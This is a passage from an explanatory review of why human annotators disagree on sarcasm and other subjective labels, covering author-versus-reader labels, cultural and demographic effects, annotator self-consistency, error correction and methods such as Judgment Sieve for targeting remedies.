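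Length may also help explain why the reviews drew very few complaints about missing context. Filatova collected whole reviews, which may have been long enough to carry their own context and longer than the Reddit comments, which averaged three to four sentences. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Schaekermann and colleagues used the 40 shortest of the closely split reviews, which should have drawn more of these complaints if length were the main reason.

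The purpose of a review probably matters more. Reviewers write for strangers who have no other context, whereas Reddit commenters are often replying to someone and can assume that readers have seen the rest of the conversation. To test this, researchers could give the workers who label reviews a button that opens the product page and the reviewer's other reviews. If the workers pressed it as often as the students did, the questionnaire would explain the low figure, not the reviews.

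### When a majority of readers is wrong

The Reddit commenters never confirmed what they had meant, so a comment's final label was still a guess. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had already posted. Each user also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote its message without the sarcasm. Three other people then labelled some of the tweets without seeing the users' labels, explanations or rewrites. The table compares their majority vote with the users' own labels.

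| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Oprea and Magdy summarise the readers' performance with an F-score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of tweets labelled sarcastic that really were meant that way, here 61/111, or 0.550. Recall is the share of the sarcastic tweets that readers found, here 61/87, or 0.701. The F-score is

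F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.550 × 0.701 / (0.550 + 0.701) = 0.616

This score ignores the 322 tweets that readers correctly labelled as not sarcastic, so it is much lower than the 83% of tweets on which the readers' majority label matched the author's. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would score 0.32.

Agreement was higher between the majority vote and the authors (a kappa of about 0.51, calculated from the table) than between pairs of readers (0.36 to 0.39).

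But voting can't correct a mistake that every reader makes for the same reason. Three strangers would probably all take the tweet about the book signing as sincere thanks, because none of them could know how the writer had behaved. Adding ten more strangers or having the group discuss the tweet wouldn't help, since nobody would have the missing fact. The unanimous vote would make the tweet look like one of the most reliable items in the dataset. The published figures don't show how many of the 76 wrong majorities were unanimous.

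These error rates may not apply to ordinary tweets. The authors chose which tweets to submit, and people may remember their most obvious jokes or their most obscure ones. The survey also required a sarcastic tweet from everyone, including people who seldom write them. The researchers kept only 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets they received, rejecting some because the author's explanation was unclear. An author's label is the best evidence of what the author meant, but the author supplied it later, for a paid survey.

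### Sarcasm between friends

The readers of the tweets knew almost nothing about the events behind them. Jang, Braun and Frassinelli (2023), in *Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Between Close Friends*, removed most of that disadvantage by inventing the events. They asked 60 people to imagine 32 situations with a best friend called Steve. In one situation, Steve cancels a visit to a new bar yet again. Participants typed what they would say to him and afterwards rated the sarcasm of their own replies from 1 to 6. They were not asked to be sarcastic. Six other people read the situations and rated each writer's replies on the same scale.

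The observers still differed. The researchers report a value of 0.75 for the intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistent ratings are, and call it moderate to good. For the same ratings, *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* gives only 0.46 for Kendall's W, another measure of agreement. The two figures are compatible if the 0.75 describes the average of six observers' ratings, because both then imply a correlation of about 0.33 to 0.35 between pairs of observers.

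Writers and observers mostly associated sarcasm with the same things, especially friendly or hilarious mockery, but observers linked it more strongly than writers did to clever remarks and gentle criticism. The researchers suggest that people read more into remarks they receive. The ratings support this only indirectly, because writers reported their own intentions while observers guessed at them.

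The team later added 40 situations and 128 writers, bringing the collection to about 7,000 replies. Writers rated 31% of their replies sarcastic, and observers rated 34% sarcastic. Despite these similar totals, writers and observers differed widely over individual replies, and *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) examines those differences.

In one situation, Steve asks about the plan for a date that evening, and the reply is "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig". The person who wrote the reply gave it the highest possible sarcasm rating, and an observer gave it the lowest. Nothing in the reply or the situation explains the writer's rating, which could reflect a private joke or a rating mistake.

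In another example, Steve once spent half a year in Japan and has brought up Japanese customs at every meal for the two years since. The writer replies, "That's cool to hear!" An observer assumed the writer was extremely annoyed and rated the reply completely sarcastic, but the writer reported no annoyance and no sarcasm.

Both writers and observers had rated how annoyed the writer was, so Jang and Frassinelli could test whether mood explained such mismatches. Observers' sarcasm ratings were closer to the writer's when the writer's annoyance and sarcasm were both high or both low, and observers who judged the annoyance correctly then also tended to judge the sarcasm correctly. Recognising the writer's mood did not help when the writer was sarcastic without being annoyed, or annoyed without being sarcastic. Annoyance is a useful clue to sarcasm in general, but it misleads observers in these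 cases.

In the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, the task for this collection was to predict the observers' ratings, so a system could win without working out what any writer had meant. The best system predicted the distribution of ratings for a reply with an average error of 0.75 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.17 for always predicting the most common pattern.

In one example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Steve says "hi!", the reply is "hi", and four observers rate the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2. Missing facts may explain little of this disagreement, since all four read the same short exchange and it is hard to think of any background that only some of them were assuming. They may have used the scale differently. The winning system gained a lot from using each observer's ratings of other replies, which fits this explanation.

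### When context starts a dispute

Adding context can also give people something new to disagree about. In *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024) had 18 people write replies to 24 scenes adapted from *Friends*. In one scene, Ryan is crying in a bar because his marriage has ended. He says he wants to be married again, just as a woman in a wedding dress walks in. One reply was "There you go Ryan, a bride for you!"

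Other people rated the replies in three versions: the reply alone, the reply after a short context (about 26 words) containing only what had been said, and the reply after a longer description of the scene (about 66 words). Three people rated each version.

| Context shown | Ratings of "sarcastic" | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement implied by kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 0.18 | 68% |
| Short | 40% | 0.13 | 58% |
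| Long | 43% | 0.10 | 56% |

Context made people perceive more sarcasm in this study, whereas on Reddit it mostly made them perceive less irony. The difference is probably due to who chose when context was shown. The students in the Reddit study asked for it when they already suspected irony but were unsure, and they often found that their suspicion was unfounded. In this study the researchers chose when to show it, and they included plain replies that nobody would have suspected of sarcasm without it.

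This suggests why context might lower agreement. Most people would probably label "That's cool to hear!" as sincere if they saw it by itself. Once they learn that Steve has been talking about Japan for two years, they have to decide whether the writer is being patient or mocking him. The observer who heard sarcasm was wrong about what the writer meant.

The evidence that context reduced agreement is weaker than it looks in the table. The drop in kappa is small, and the researchers report no test of it. On the original six-point scale, the average correlation between raters was about 0.21 without context, 0.21 with a short context and 0.19 with a long one. Context clearly didn't increase agreement, but it may not have reduced it either. The researchers also don't compare the raters' answers with the writers' own ratings, so hearing more sarcasm doesn't necessarily mean the raters recognised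 it better.

Context is most likely to settle a dispute when annotators have assumed different facts and the new information shows which assumption is true. Two people who disagreed about the betting tweet could hardly keep reading it literally after learning about the lost 295,000, though they might still disagree about whether playing down a disaster counts as sarcasm. The information also has to be sufficient, since knowing only the forum would have suggested the wrong reading of the comment about Cruz. The main experiment linked missing context to correct resolutions in the relation task, but that task had rules for incomplete sentences.

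Often nobody can supply the information that would settle what the author meant. An anonymous reviewer may be unreachable, other people in a conversation may have deleted their posts, and even the author may not remember their mood when they wrote a remark years ago. Annotators can then only guess at the author's intention, even when they all agree. They can say how the remark comes across to a stranger, but those labels can't be used to test whether a model recognises what authors mean.

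## Differences and mistakes among annotators

Two annotators can share a definition of sarcasm, read the same text with the same context and still choose different labels. Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, had two Indian linguists relabel tweets that Americans had already labelled. One tweet read "Suns out and I'm working, #yay". Its American label was "sarcastic", presumably because the writer was stuck at work on a lovely day. The linguists, thinking of temperatures in India, weren't sure a sunny day was pleasant and labelled the tweet not sarcastic.

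Other differences between annotators could divide them over the same tweet.

| Difference | How it could change the label | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | The annotator doesn't think of sunshine as a treat | People from the same place make the same unusual choices |
| Taste | The annotator enjoys work and finds "#yay" believable | One person leans the same way on similar items |
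| Values | The annotator thinks of work as a duty and doesn't expect complaints about it | People with similar convictions lean the same way, mostly on moral and political topics |
| Expertise | The annotator doesn't know that people use "#yay" ironically | Newcomers miss what experienced readers notice |
| Inattention | The annotator skips "and I'm working" | Errors are scattered, and the annotator corrects them on a second look |
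| Inconsistency | The annotator is undecided and answers differently next week | One person gives both labels to the same item |

The first four differences are systematic because they consistently push an annotator in the same direction. Slips and indecision are closer to random. The division isn't strict, since carelessness can also be systematic, as when a worker clicks "not sarcastic" on everything to finish sooner.

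### Indian annotators and American sarcasm

The two linguists labelled 2,278 tweets and 5,854 posts from discussion forums. The kappas below measure their agreement with each other and with the American labels.

| Comparison | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| First linguist and American labels | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Second linguist and American labels | 0.51 | 0.29 |

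The two linguists agreed with each other more than either did with the Americans, as one would expect if culture mattered. But besides sharing a nationality, both were women over 50 who had spent more than 8,000 hours annotating English documents, whereas the American labels for the forum posts came from Mechanical Turk workers. No American linguists of the same age and experience took part, so the study can't separate the effect of culture from that of training.

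Nationality also can't explain why the second linguist agreed with the Americans much less than the first did on the forum posts. The published percentages imply that she labelled about 840 posts sarcastic, not many more than the Americans' 742, but only about 300 posts were on both lists. On the tweets, the two linguists labelled roughly 750 and 820 as sarcastic, compared with the Americans' 506. The linguists told the researchers that they had become suspicious of every sentence, which could happen to anyone who spends weeks looking for sarcasm.

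The annotators' comments are better evidence of cultural gaps than the kappas. They had to look up Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose life support was the subject of a long court battle, before they could judge a sarcastic remark about her. They took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" as sincere because they hadn't considered that the commute might be long or that "sent home" might mean fired. Another tweet was about footballers at West Ham, an English club, so some of the missing knowledge was more about football than about America.

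Annotators can look up unfamiliar names and slang, and the linguists did both. Missing context is harder to notice when every word is familiar. For example, someone reading the tweet about working in the sun would see no sign that they need to check how its author feels about sunshine.

Joshi and colleagues also trained simple models on each set of labels and tested them against the American ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random sarcastic text above a random non-sarcastic one. Training on the Indian labels instead of the American ones lowered AUC from 0.816 to 0.771 for tweets and from 0.734 to 0.669 for forum posts. Neither drop was statistically significant, but AUC fell on both datasets, and each test used only five splits of the data, so it could easily have missed a real loss.

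### Hate speech labels from five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hateful or not. Five people from each country labelled every post, and their majority vote became the country's label. The countries' labels differed on 692 posts (44%).

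Two of the researchers read 400 of these posts and judged why annotators from different countries had labelled them differently. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason they gave, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. An annotator who recognises a hateful-sounding remark as mockery of bigots may call it harmless, while one who takes it literally calls it hateful. But the researchers inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the annotators, and their own first judgements agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.56). The result shows that sarcasm was common in disputed posts, but not that people in different countries understood it differently.

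The figure of 692 also overstates the effect of nationality. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post, ignoring their countries. These panels disagreed on about 19% of the posts, compared with 21% for two national panels. If the same ratio held for five panels, random ones would still have disagreed on roughly 620 posts, because five votes are a small sample.

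Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74% of the posts, compared with 81% for random panels, while Australia and Britain agreed on almost 84%. Countries whose cultural norms were further apart, according to a published index, tended to agree less. Singapore's labels were the most unusual overall, but the researchers had recruited its annotators through a platform they used for no other country. They acknowledge that platforms attract different kinds of people, so the platform may account for part of Singapore's difference.

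### Group averages and individual annotators

Other traits matter too, at least on average. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), Pei and Jurgens found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness varied systematically with annotators' age, gender, race and education.

Such averages are a poor guide to what any one person will answer. If 60% of one group and 50% of another find a joke offensive, the groups do differ, but assuming that everyone in the first group is offended would be wrong for 40% of them. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which is named after this mistake, reports that adding annotators' sociodemographic groups to a model that predicted their individual labels for toxic comments did not significantly improve its predictions. This doesn't show that the groups were alike, because the original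 model already learned each annotator's habits, which would include any effect of age or background.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of tweets that might be sexist, attributes 92% of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets, and the other 8% to annotators' demographics and unexplained error. Yet the odds that a Black annotator called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator, and the odds for a Latino annotator were 0.46 times those for a White annotator.

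These findings are compatible, because an annotator's demographic group matters more when the tweet is ambiguous. If a White annotator has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, the same odds ratios give a Black annotator an 85% chance and a Latino annotator a 32% chance. If the White annotator's chance is 1%, the Black annotator's is about 5%. A project could therefore find that demographics explain little overall, yet get different labels for its borderline items if it hired annotators from different groups.

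Age and nationality may partly stand in for traits that affect labels more directly. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Values could affect sarcasm labels in the same way. The Reddit comment that called Ted Cruz's marathon speech a "Great idea" is likely to sound sincere to someone who admired the speech and absurd to someone who hated it, whatever their age or country.

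Researchers can also look for groups in the labels themselves, as Kairam and Heer did. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed, using no personal information. They sorted eleven people who had labelled the sentiment of texts in Nigerian Pidgin into three groups. The method fixes the number of groups beforehand, based on the smallest number of labels that any item received, so this result is not evidence of three distinct perspectives.

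### Annotators who contradict themselves

All these comparisons assume that each annotator would give the same answer if asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Consistency is Key* by giving 16 crowd workers the same items twice, two weeks apart, with 50 items for each of four tasks. The workers contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

| Task | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
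|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their answers. None of the tasks was about sarcasm. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items.

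The overall figure has more than one explanation. Annotators who give their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85% of the time will repeat themselves about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Annotators who are certain about half the items and answer the rest at random will also repeat themselves about 75% of the time.

Self-contradiction limits how far different people can agree. Suppose that one annotator has a probability *p* of calling a remark sarcastic each time they see it, a second has a probability *q*, and neither remembers earlier answers. The first repeats an answer with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the two agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). It follows that

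agreement between them = average of their self-agreement − (*p* − *q*)²

For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, the annotators repeat themselves 82% and 52% of the time, an average of 67%. They agree with each other 58% of the time, which is lower by (*p* − *q*)², or nine percentage points. This square is never negative, so two annotators can't agree with each other more often than they repeat themselves on average, and the two rates are equal only if *p* = *q*. The same limit applies to questions with three or more possible answers.

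The workers' self-agreement was 74.2%, so even 16 people with identical tastes and values would have disagreed on about 26% of these items. The workers disagreed on 33%. By this calculation, lasting differences between people account for only 7.5 of the 33 percentage points.

Few projects could do this calculation with their own data. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a collection of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

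Giving annotators the same items again was also meant to show why they disagree. Annotators who stick to their own answers but differ from others probably have different views, while those who change their answers may find the item ambiguous or be working carelessly. To check this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories were unrelated to the measured agreement. The two researchers' agreement with each other was also low (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47), so the test may have failed because the sorting was unreliable.

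### Showing annotators the item again

Mistakes are easier to identify if annotators can reconsider a particular answer. In *Analyzing Disagreements*, Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier (2008) asked nine people to find metaphors in 151 British newspaper articles about European politics. One article described a treaty as a train still on the rails. Annotators marked only the paragraphs that contained a metaphor of a given type, so an unmarked paragraph could mean that an annotator had rejected a metaphor or had never noticed it.

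At least four weeks after marking an article, seven of the nine annotators saw its marked paragraphs again and accepted or rejected each suggested metaphor. Some metaphors had been marked by at least four of the nine, and that much agreement was very unlikely to arise by chance. Annotators who had originally left one of these metaphors unmarked accepted it 91% of the time, so most of these disagreements were apparently slips of attention.

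The researchers had mixed in randomly placed marks, and annotators accepted only 6% of them, so they weren't accepting everything. But random marks are usually easy to reject, and some annotators may still have accepted plausible suggestions they would never have made themselves. In that case, 91% overstates the share of slips.

Annotators later rejected 23% of their own marks on metaphors that fewer than four people had marked, compared with 4% for the well-supported metaphors. They may have made a mistake the first time or never been sure, so it would be wrong to treat all these marks as minority opinions.

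### Asking for reasons and checking them later

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' written explanations to identify labelling errors. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs. They could give a pair several labels but had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

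In one pair, the first statement was that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators had to decide whether this fits the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One called it a contradiction because the price in the text is 5 or 6 cents. At least one of the others pointed out that the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. The annotator who chose contradiction later rejected their own explanation, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense.

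Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). Removing the ones they rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69. Some of that second increase is automatic, since the rule removes views that most of the others reject. After annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels.

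Asking annotators to check their own answers avoids overruling anyone, but it misses mistakes they make consistently. An annotator who always confuses "as low as" with "as high as" will approve the same wrong explanation a month later. Annotators may also reject a good answer because they have just read three explanations for a different one.

Written reasons can also show that a disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026), which studies explanations for the same sentence-pair task as *VariErr NLI*, finds cases in which annotators chose different labels but gave similar explanations.

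### How researchers classify disagreements

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, classified disagreements about Reddit comments with the help of the people who had disagreed. Annotators had identified each comment's main toxic implication and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned. They then reviewed their answers alongside everyone else's and sorted the disagreements into five categories:

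- **Error:** at least one annotator made a mistake.
- **Orthogonal:** the answers differ but are all correct.
- **Conditional:** the disagreement follows from an earlier one. For example, annotators who chose different targets will describe those targets differently.
- **Subjective:** the annotators interpret the comment differently but accept each other's interpretations as valid.
- **Disjunct:** the disagreement fits none of the other categories, usually because the annotators reject each other's interpretations.

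Annotators can give different answers that are all correct. One commenter suggested that the Turkish president, Erdogan, had abandoned secularism and asked whether an earthquake was a punishment from God. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, another bad behaviour by Erdogan and a third bad behaviour by his government. The comment implies all three, but each annotator could record only one.

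Depending on the question, annotators originally gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. After the researchers corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. However, the analysis covered only 47 of 499 English comments, and the annotators had already agreed on basic matters about all 47, such as whether there was a toxic implication, so it provides little evidence about more fundamental disagreements.

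Other researchers have classified disagreements without asking the annotators. For *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a linguist read 2,574 tweets on which five workers had disagreed about offensiveness and chose the most likely reason for each disagreement. Xu and Jurgens group causes by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotator. The table shows where the causes of disagreements about sarcasm would fit.

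| Cause | Sandri and colleagues | Xu and Jurgens |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition or missing instructions | No category | Task |
| Contradictory evidence or double reading | Ambiguity, which includes sarcasm | Data |
| Missing context | Missing information | Data |
| Taste and values | Subjectivity | Annotator |
| Cultural knowledge | Ambiguity, missing information or subjectivity | Annotator |
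| Lack of expertise | No category | Annotator |
| Slips and careless work | Sloppy annotation | Annotator |
| Inconsistency over time | No category | Annotator, or task if tiredness or the order of items causes it |

Sandri and colleagues have no category for unclear definitions because they classify tweets, and a tweet doesn't show what instructions its annotators received. Xu and Jurgens make a related criticism, that the linguist inferred personal bias from a tweet's divisive topic without knowing anything about the people who had labelled it. Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic from random variation, but as a way to organise research, and they did not use it to classify individual disputes. They acknowledge that the three sources can't always be separated cleanly.

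The linguist attributed the disagreement on 1,699 of the tweets (66%) to subjectivity and on only 12 to sloppy work. The second figure is probably low partly because strict quality checks had already excluded poor workers. But the linguist could also recognize a mistake only when the label was obviously wrong. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a tweet about Donald Trump, personal bias would still seem a plausible explanation because of the topic. The 12 cases are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the number of mistakes.

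### Correcting mistakes and overruling people

Annotators can usually correct a slip once they look at the item again. They can also look up missing knowledge, as the linguists did with Terri Schiavo. Lack of expertise takes longer to fix, and in the main experiment, groups that thought a case needed expertise were less likely to agree on the right answer. It also isn't always obvious who the expert is. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. A project that automatically trusted the academics could have discarded the better-informed labels.

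An annotator who changes their answer on the same item from week to week has no settled view. Another person's argument may help them decide, but they could also just agree with whoever spoke last. Asking them to label the item several times would at least show that they are unsure, which a single label would not.

Differences in taste and values can remain even when annotators know everything relevant, read carefully and answer consistently. In one tweet from the study by Sandri and colleagues, the writer predicts that a second wave of Covid is "about to be a bitch". Some people find the word offensive wherever it appears, while others read it only as emphasis. A project can adopt a rule that swearing at a virus doesn't count as offensive, and everyone can apply it, but the rule overrules the first group without changing their minds.

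Calling a dispute subjective can also excuse bad work. *ARTICLE*, a paper on estimating annotation quality, points out that poor work is hard to distinguish from sincere differences of opinion in subjective tasks. A worker who answers at random can claim to have an unusual sense of humour, and a manager who doesn't want to pay for checks can attribute inconsistent labels to diversity of opinion. This difficulty can also lead a project to reject honest workers with unusual but consistent views.

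Having annotators label some items twice helps to separate real differences of opinion from mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, a worker who clicks at random repeats only about half their answers, while one with a firm minority view repeats most of them. This test would miss a worker who always clicks "not sarcastic", because their answers are perfectly consistent. They would also usually agree with the majority, since sarcasm is rare. Including a few unmistakably sarcastic remarks would catch that worker. For an individual disputed label, the project can ask the annotator for a reason. An explanation that the person who tweeted "#yay" might enjoy working shows at least that the annotator read the tweet.

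## Choosing a remedy for each dispute, and recording what remains

Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and most projects have only the votes. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) points out that label distributions alone reveal little about why annotators disagree. If three annotators call a review sarcastic and two don't, the project may need to write a rule, tell annotators which product the review is about, correct a mistaken label or accept the disagreement.

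A remedy for the wrong cause wastes effort and can make people less sure. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked workers how closely related pairs of words were, such as "bank" and "money". Workers became less certain of their ratings when the researchers added an example sentence for each word, which for "bank" was "He sat on the bank of the river". The researchers think the sentence improved workers' understanding by revealing a meaning they hadn't considered, but a project that wanted a quick, settled rating would have been better off without it.

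Going back to the annotators can narrow down the cause.

| What the annotators do when asked again | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the remark in the same way but define sarcasm differently | Unclear definition | Decide the boundary and add it to the guidelines |
| Picture different events or products | Missing context | Supply the fact, if anybody has it |
| Change an answer after seeing a phrase again | Overlooked cue or slip | Correct the label |
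| Accept that the other reading is possible too | Double reading | Record both readings |
| Know the same facts and keep repeating their own answers | Taste or values | Record the split, or adopt a rule that overrules some of them |

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Few projects can question every annotator about every disputed item. Chen and Zhang's method, Judgment Sieve, gets part of the same information from the first round of labelling. Each annotator marks the whole range of ratings they would accept, instead of one point on a scale. A wide range means the annotator is unsure. If two annotators' ranges don't overlap, they disagree.

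The method turns the ranges into two scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of a worker's range. The first score, which the researchers call ambiguity, is the average width:

individual uncertainty = average of (*u* − *l*) over all workers

The second score compares workers with one another. The overlap between worker *i* and worker *j* is the share of *i*'s range that *j*'s range also covers. Wide ranges often overlap by luck, so the formula subtracts *j*'s width, which is roughly the overlap to expect if *j*'s range were in a random place:

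agreement of worker *i* = sum over every other worker *j* of [overlap of *i* with *j* − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)]

disagreement = −(average agreement over all workers)

Here are two cases with two workers each.

| | Ranges 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9 | Both ranges 0.2–0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement of each worker | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Disagreement | 0.1 | −0.4 |

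The first two workers are confident and contradict each other. The second two are equally unsure and agree completely about which ratings are acceptable.

A disagreement score of 0.1 is surprisingly low for two confident people at opposite ends of the scale. When two ranges don't overlap, the score is their average width, however far apart they are. Workers who marked 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 would score 0.5, five times as much as the confident pair, even though they are less certain and their ranges touch. A project that discusses only the items with the highest scores could therefore miss some of its sharpest disputes.

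The project gives more context for items with high individual uncertainty. When disagreement is high, a new group of workers discusses the item and writes a general guideline, which the project adds to the instructions. Items that score high on both get context first, because earlier work suggested that discussion often fails when the item itself is ambiguous. The project can repeat the process until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

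The two scores can't separate all the causes of disagreement about sarcasm. Two readers of the tweet about making "5 grand" could feel certain of opposite answers. Their ranges would be narrow and far apart, so someone following the method would write a guideline when the readers need a fact. A reader who finds both meanings of the kettle review plausible would mark a wide range, and someone following the method would then look for context that might not exist.

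The method also needs a scale, so for yes-or-no labels Chen and Zhang suggest letting each annotator give probabilities. A project could then measure both how unsure each annotator is and how far the annotators differ, but Chen and Zhang did not test this.

### How well targeted remedies worked

Chen and Zhang tested the remedies on 50 word pairs and on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which workers rated for toxicity. For each task, 25 workers rated the items without help, another 25 with added context, and another 25 with extra guidelines. The context for a comment was the comment it replied to. Each worker rated ten items, so five workers in each group rated each item.

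Another 40 workers discussed the items and wrote the guidelines. They wrote, for example, that opposites such as light and dark are similar, and that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. The workers who then used the guidelines had not joined any discussion, so the results show the effect of written rules and not of persuasion.

| Items | Remedy | What the researchers measured | Word similarity | Toxicity |
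|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for individual uncertainty | Context | Individual uncertainty | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Top tenth for disagreement | Guidelines | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| All items | Context | Disagreement | +2.06% | +3.54% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but neither of the two increases met the researchers' threshold for significance, so the evidence that giving everybody context creates disagreement is weak. Guidelines also made individual workers less sure about the word pairs with the most disagreement, perhaps because the new rules gave them more to consider.

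With 50 items per task, the top tenth is only five. Items with extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average on a second measurement, an effect known as regression to the mean. Suppose the average item scores 0.4 for uncertainty and the top five average 0.6, but half of that gap is due to which workers happened to rate them. A new set of workers should then give the five an average of 0.5. This 17% fall, without any remedy, is not far below the reductions in the table.

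Chen and Zhang don't mention this effect, and they had no comparison group rate the items again without help. Their design does include a partial check, because regression should lower the scores whichever remedy the new workers receive. Scores fell significantly only with the matching remedy, which suggests that regression isn't the whole explanation. But they report significant differences only from the original ratings, and apparently none between the two remedies. Guidelines that made workers less sure could also have hidden a fall caused by regression. The targeted remedies therefore probably helped, but by less than the reported percentages.

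*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how selecting disputed items can mislead researchers. On summaries of computer code that people had rated differently, the language model GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than a human rater did. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the model's place and chose the disputed items without using that person's ratings. That rater showed much the same apparent advantage. The other raters looked worse partly because the researchers had picked items on which those raters disagreed.

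For larger panels, He and colleagues used one group of raters to choose the disputed items and a separate group to measure agreement on them. A repeat of the Judgment Sieve experiment could likewise choose the five items from one group's ratings and take the "before" scores from another's.

Chen and Zhang also used their data to simulate the complete method, applying a remedy only to items in the top tenth on each score. Average uncertainty and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The simulation left at least 80% of the items unchanged, so a large overall effect was unlikely. The advantage of choosing a remedy for each item over giving every item the same one remains unproven.

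### Using language models to find disputed items

A project can also look for likely disputes before paying people to label everything. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 language models the same instructions as three doctoral students on 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science, with 100 texts per task. They measured how divided the models were on each text, from 0 for a unanimous answer to 0.5 for an even split. The average was about 0.08 on texts that the students labelled unanimously and about 0.24 on texts where the students disagreed.

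Nakamura and colleagues propose that people review the texts on which models disagree and revise the instructions until clearer wording no longer resolves any disagreements. In one task, revised instructions raised agreement among student annotators from about 0.27 to 0.64, though the students had developed the new instructions themselves.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that answers varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. When three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, their majority answer was less accurate the more they disagreed.

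A split among models, like a split among human annotators, doesn't show why an item is difficult. Models can also agree because they all lack the same context. If the sarcasm in a tweet depends on a private event, all of them would probably miss it.

### Four ways to record a 3 to 2 split

Annotators will still disagree on some items after the project team has clarified its definition, supplied the context it has and corrected careless errors. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara call the kettle review sarcastic, while Dev and Eve call it sincere.

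| Choice | What remains in the data | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the item | Nothing | An example of a remark that divides readers |
| Keep the majority label | "Sarcastic" | The two dissenting votes |
| Store a soft label | 60% sarcastic, 40% not | Who gave which answer |
| Model the individual annotators | All five labels, with each annotator's identity | Their reasons, unless the project also stores them |

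**Discarding** the review is reasonable if the text is unreadable or the annotators were careless. But if a project discards every item that annotators disagree on, its data will contain only easy cases. A model tested on those cases will look better than it is, and nobody will know how it handles a review like this one. Chen and Zhang warn that dropping such items can introduce biases that are hard to see afterwards.

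**The majority label** hides the split, which affects what a model learns. During training, the model receives a penalty for each prediction, and a common one is

penalty = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the model's predicted probability of "sarcastic" and *p* is the label. The majority label sets *p* to 1, and the soft label sets it to 0.6.

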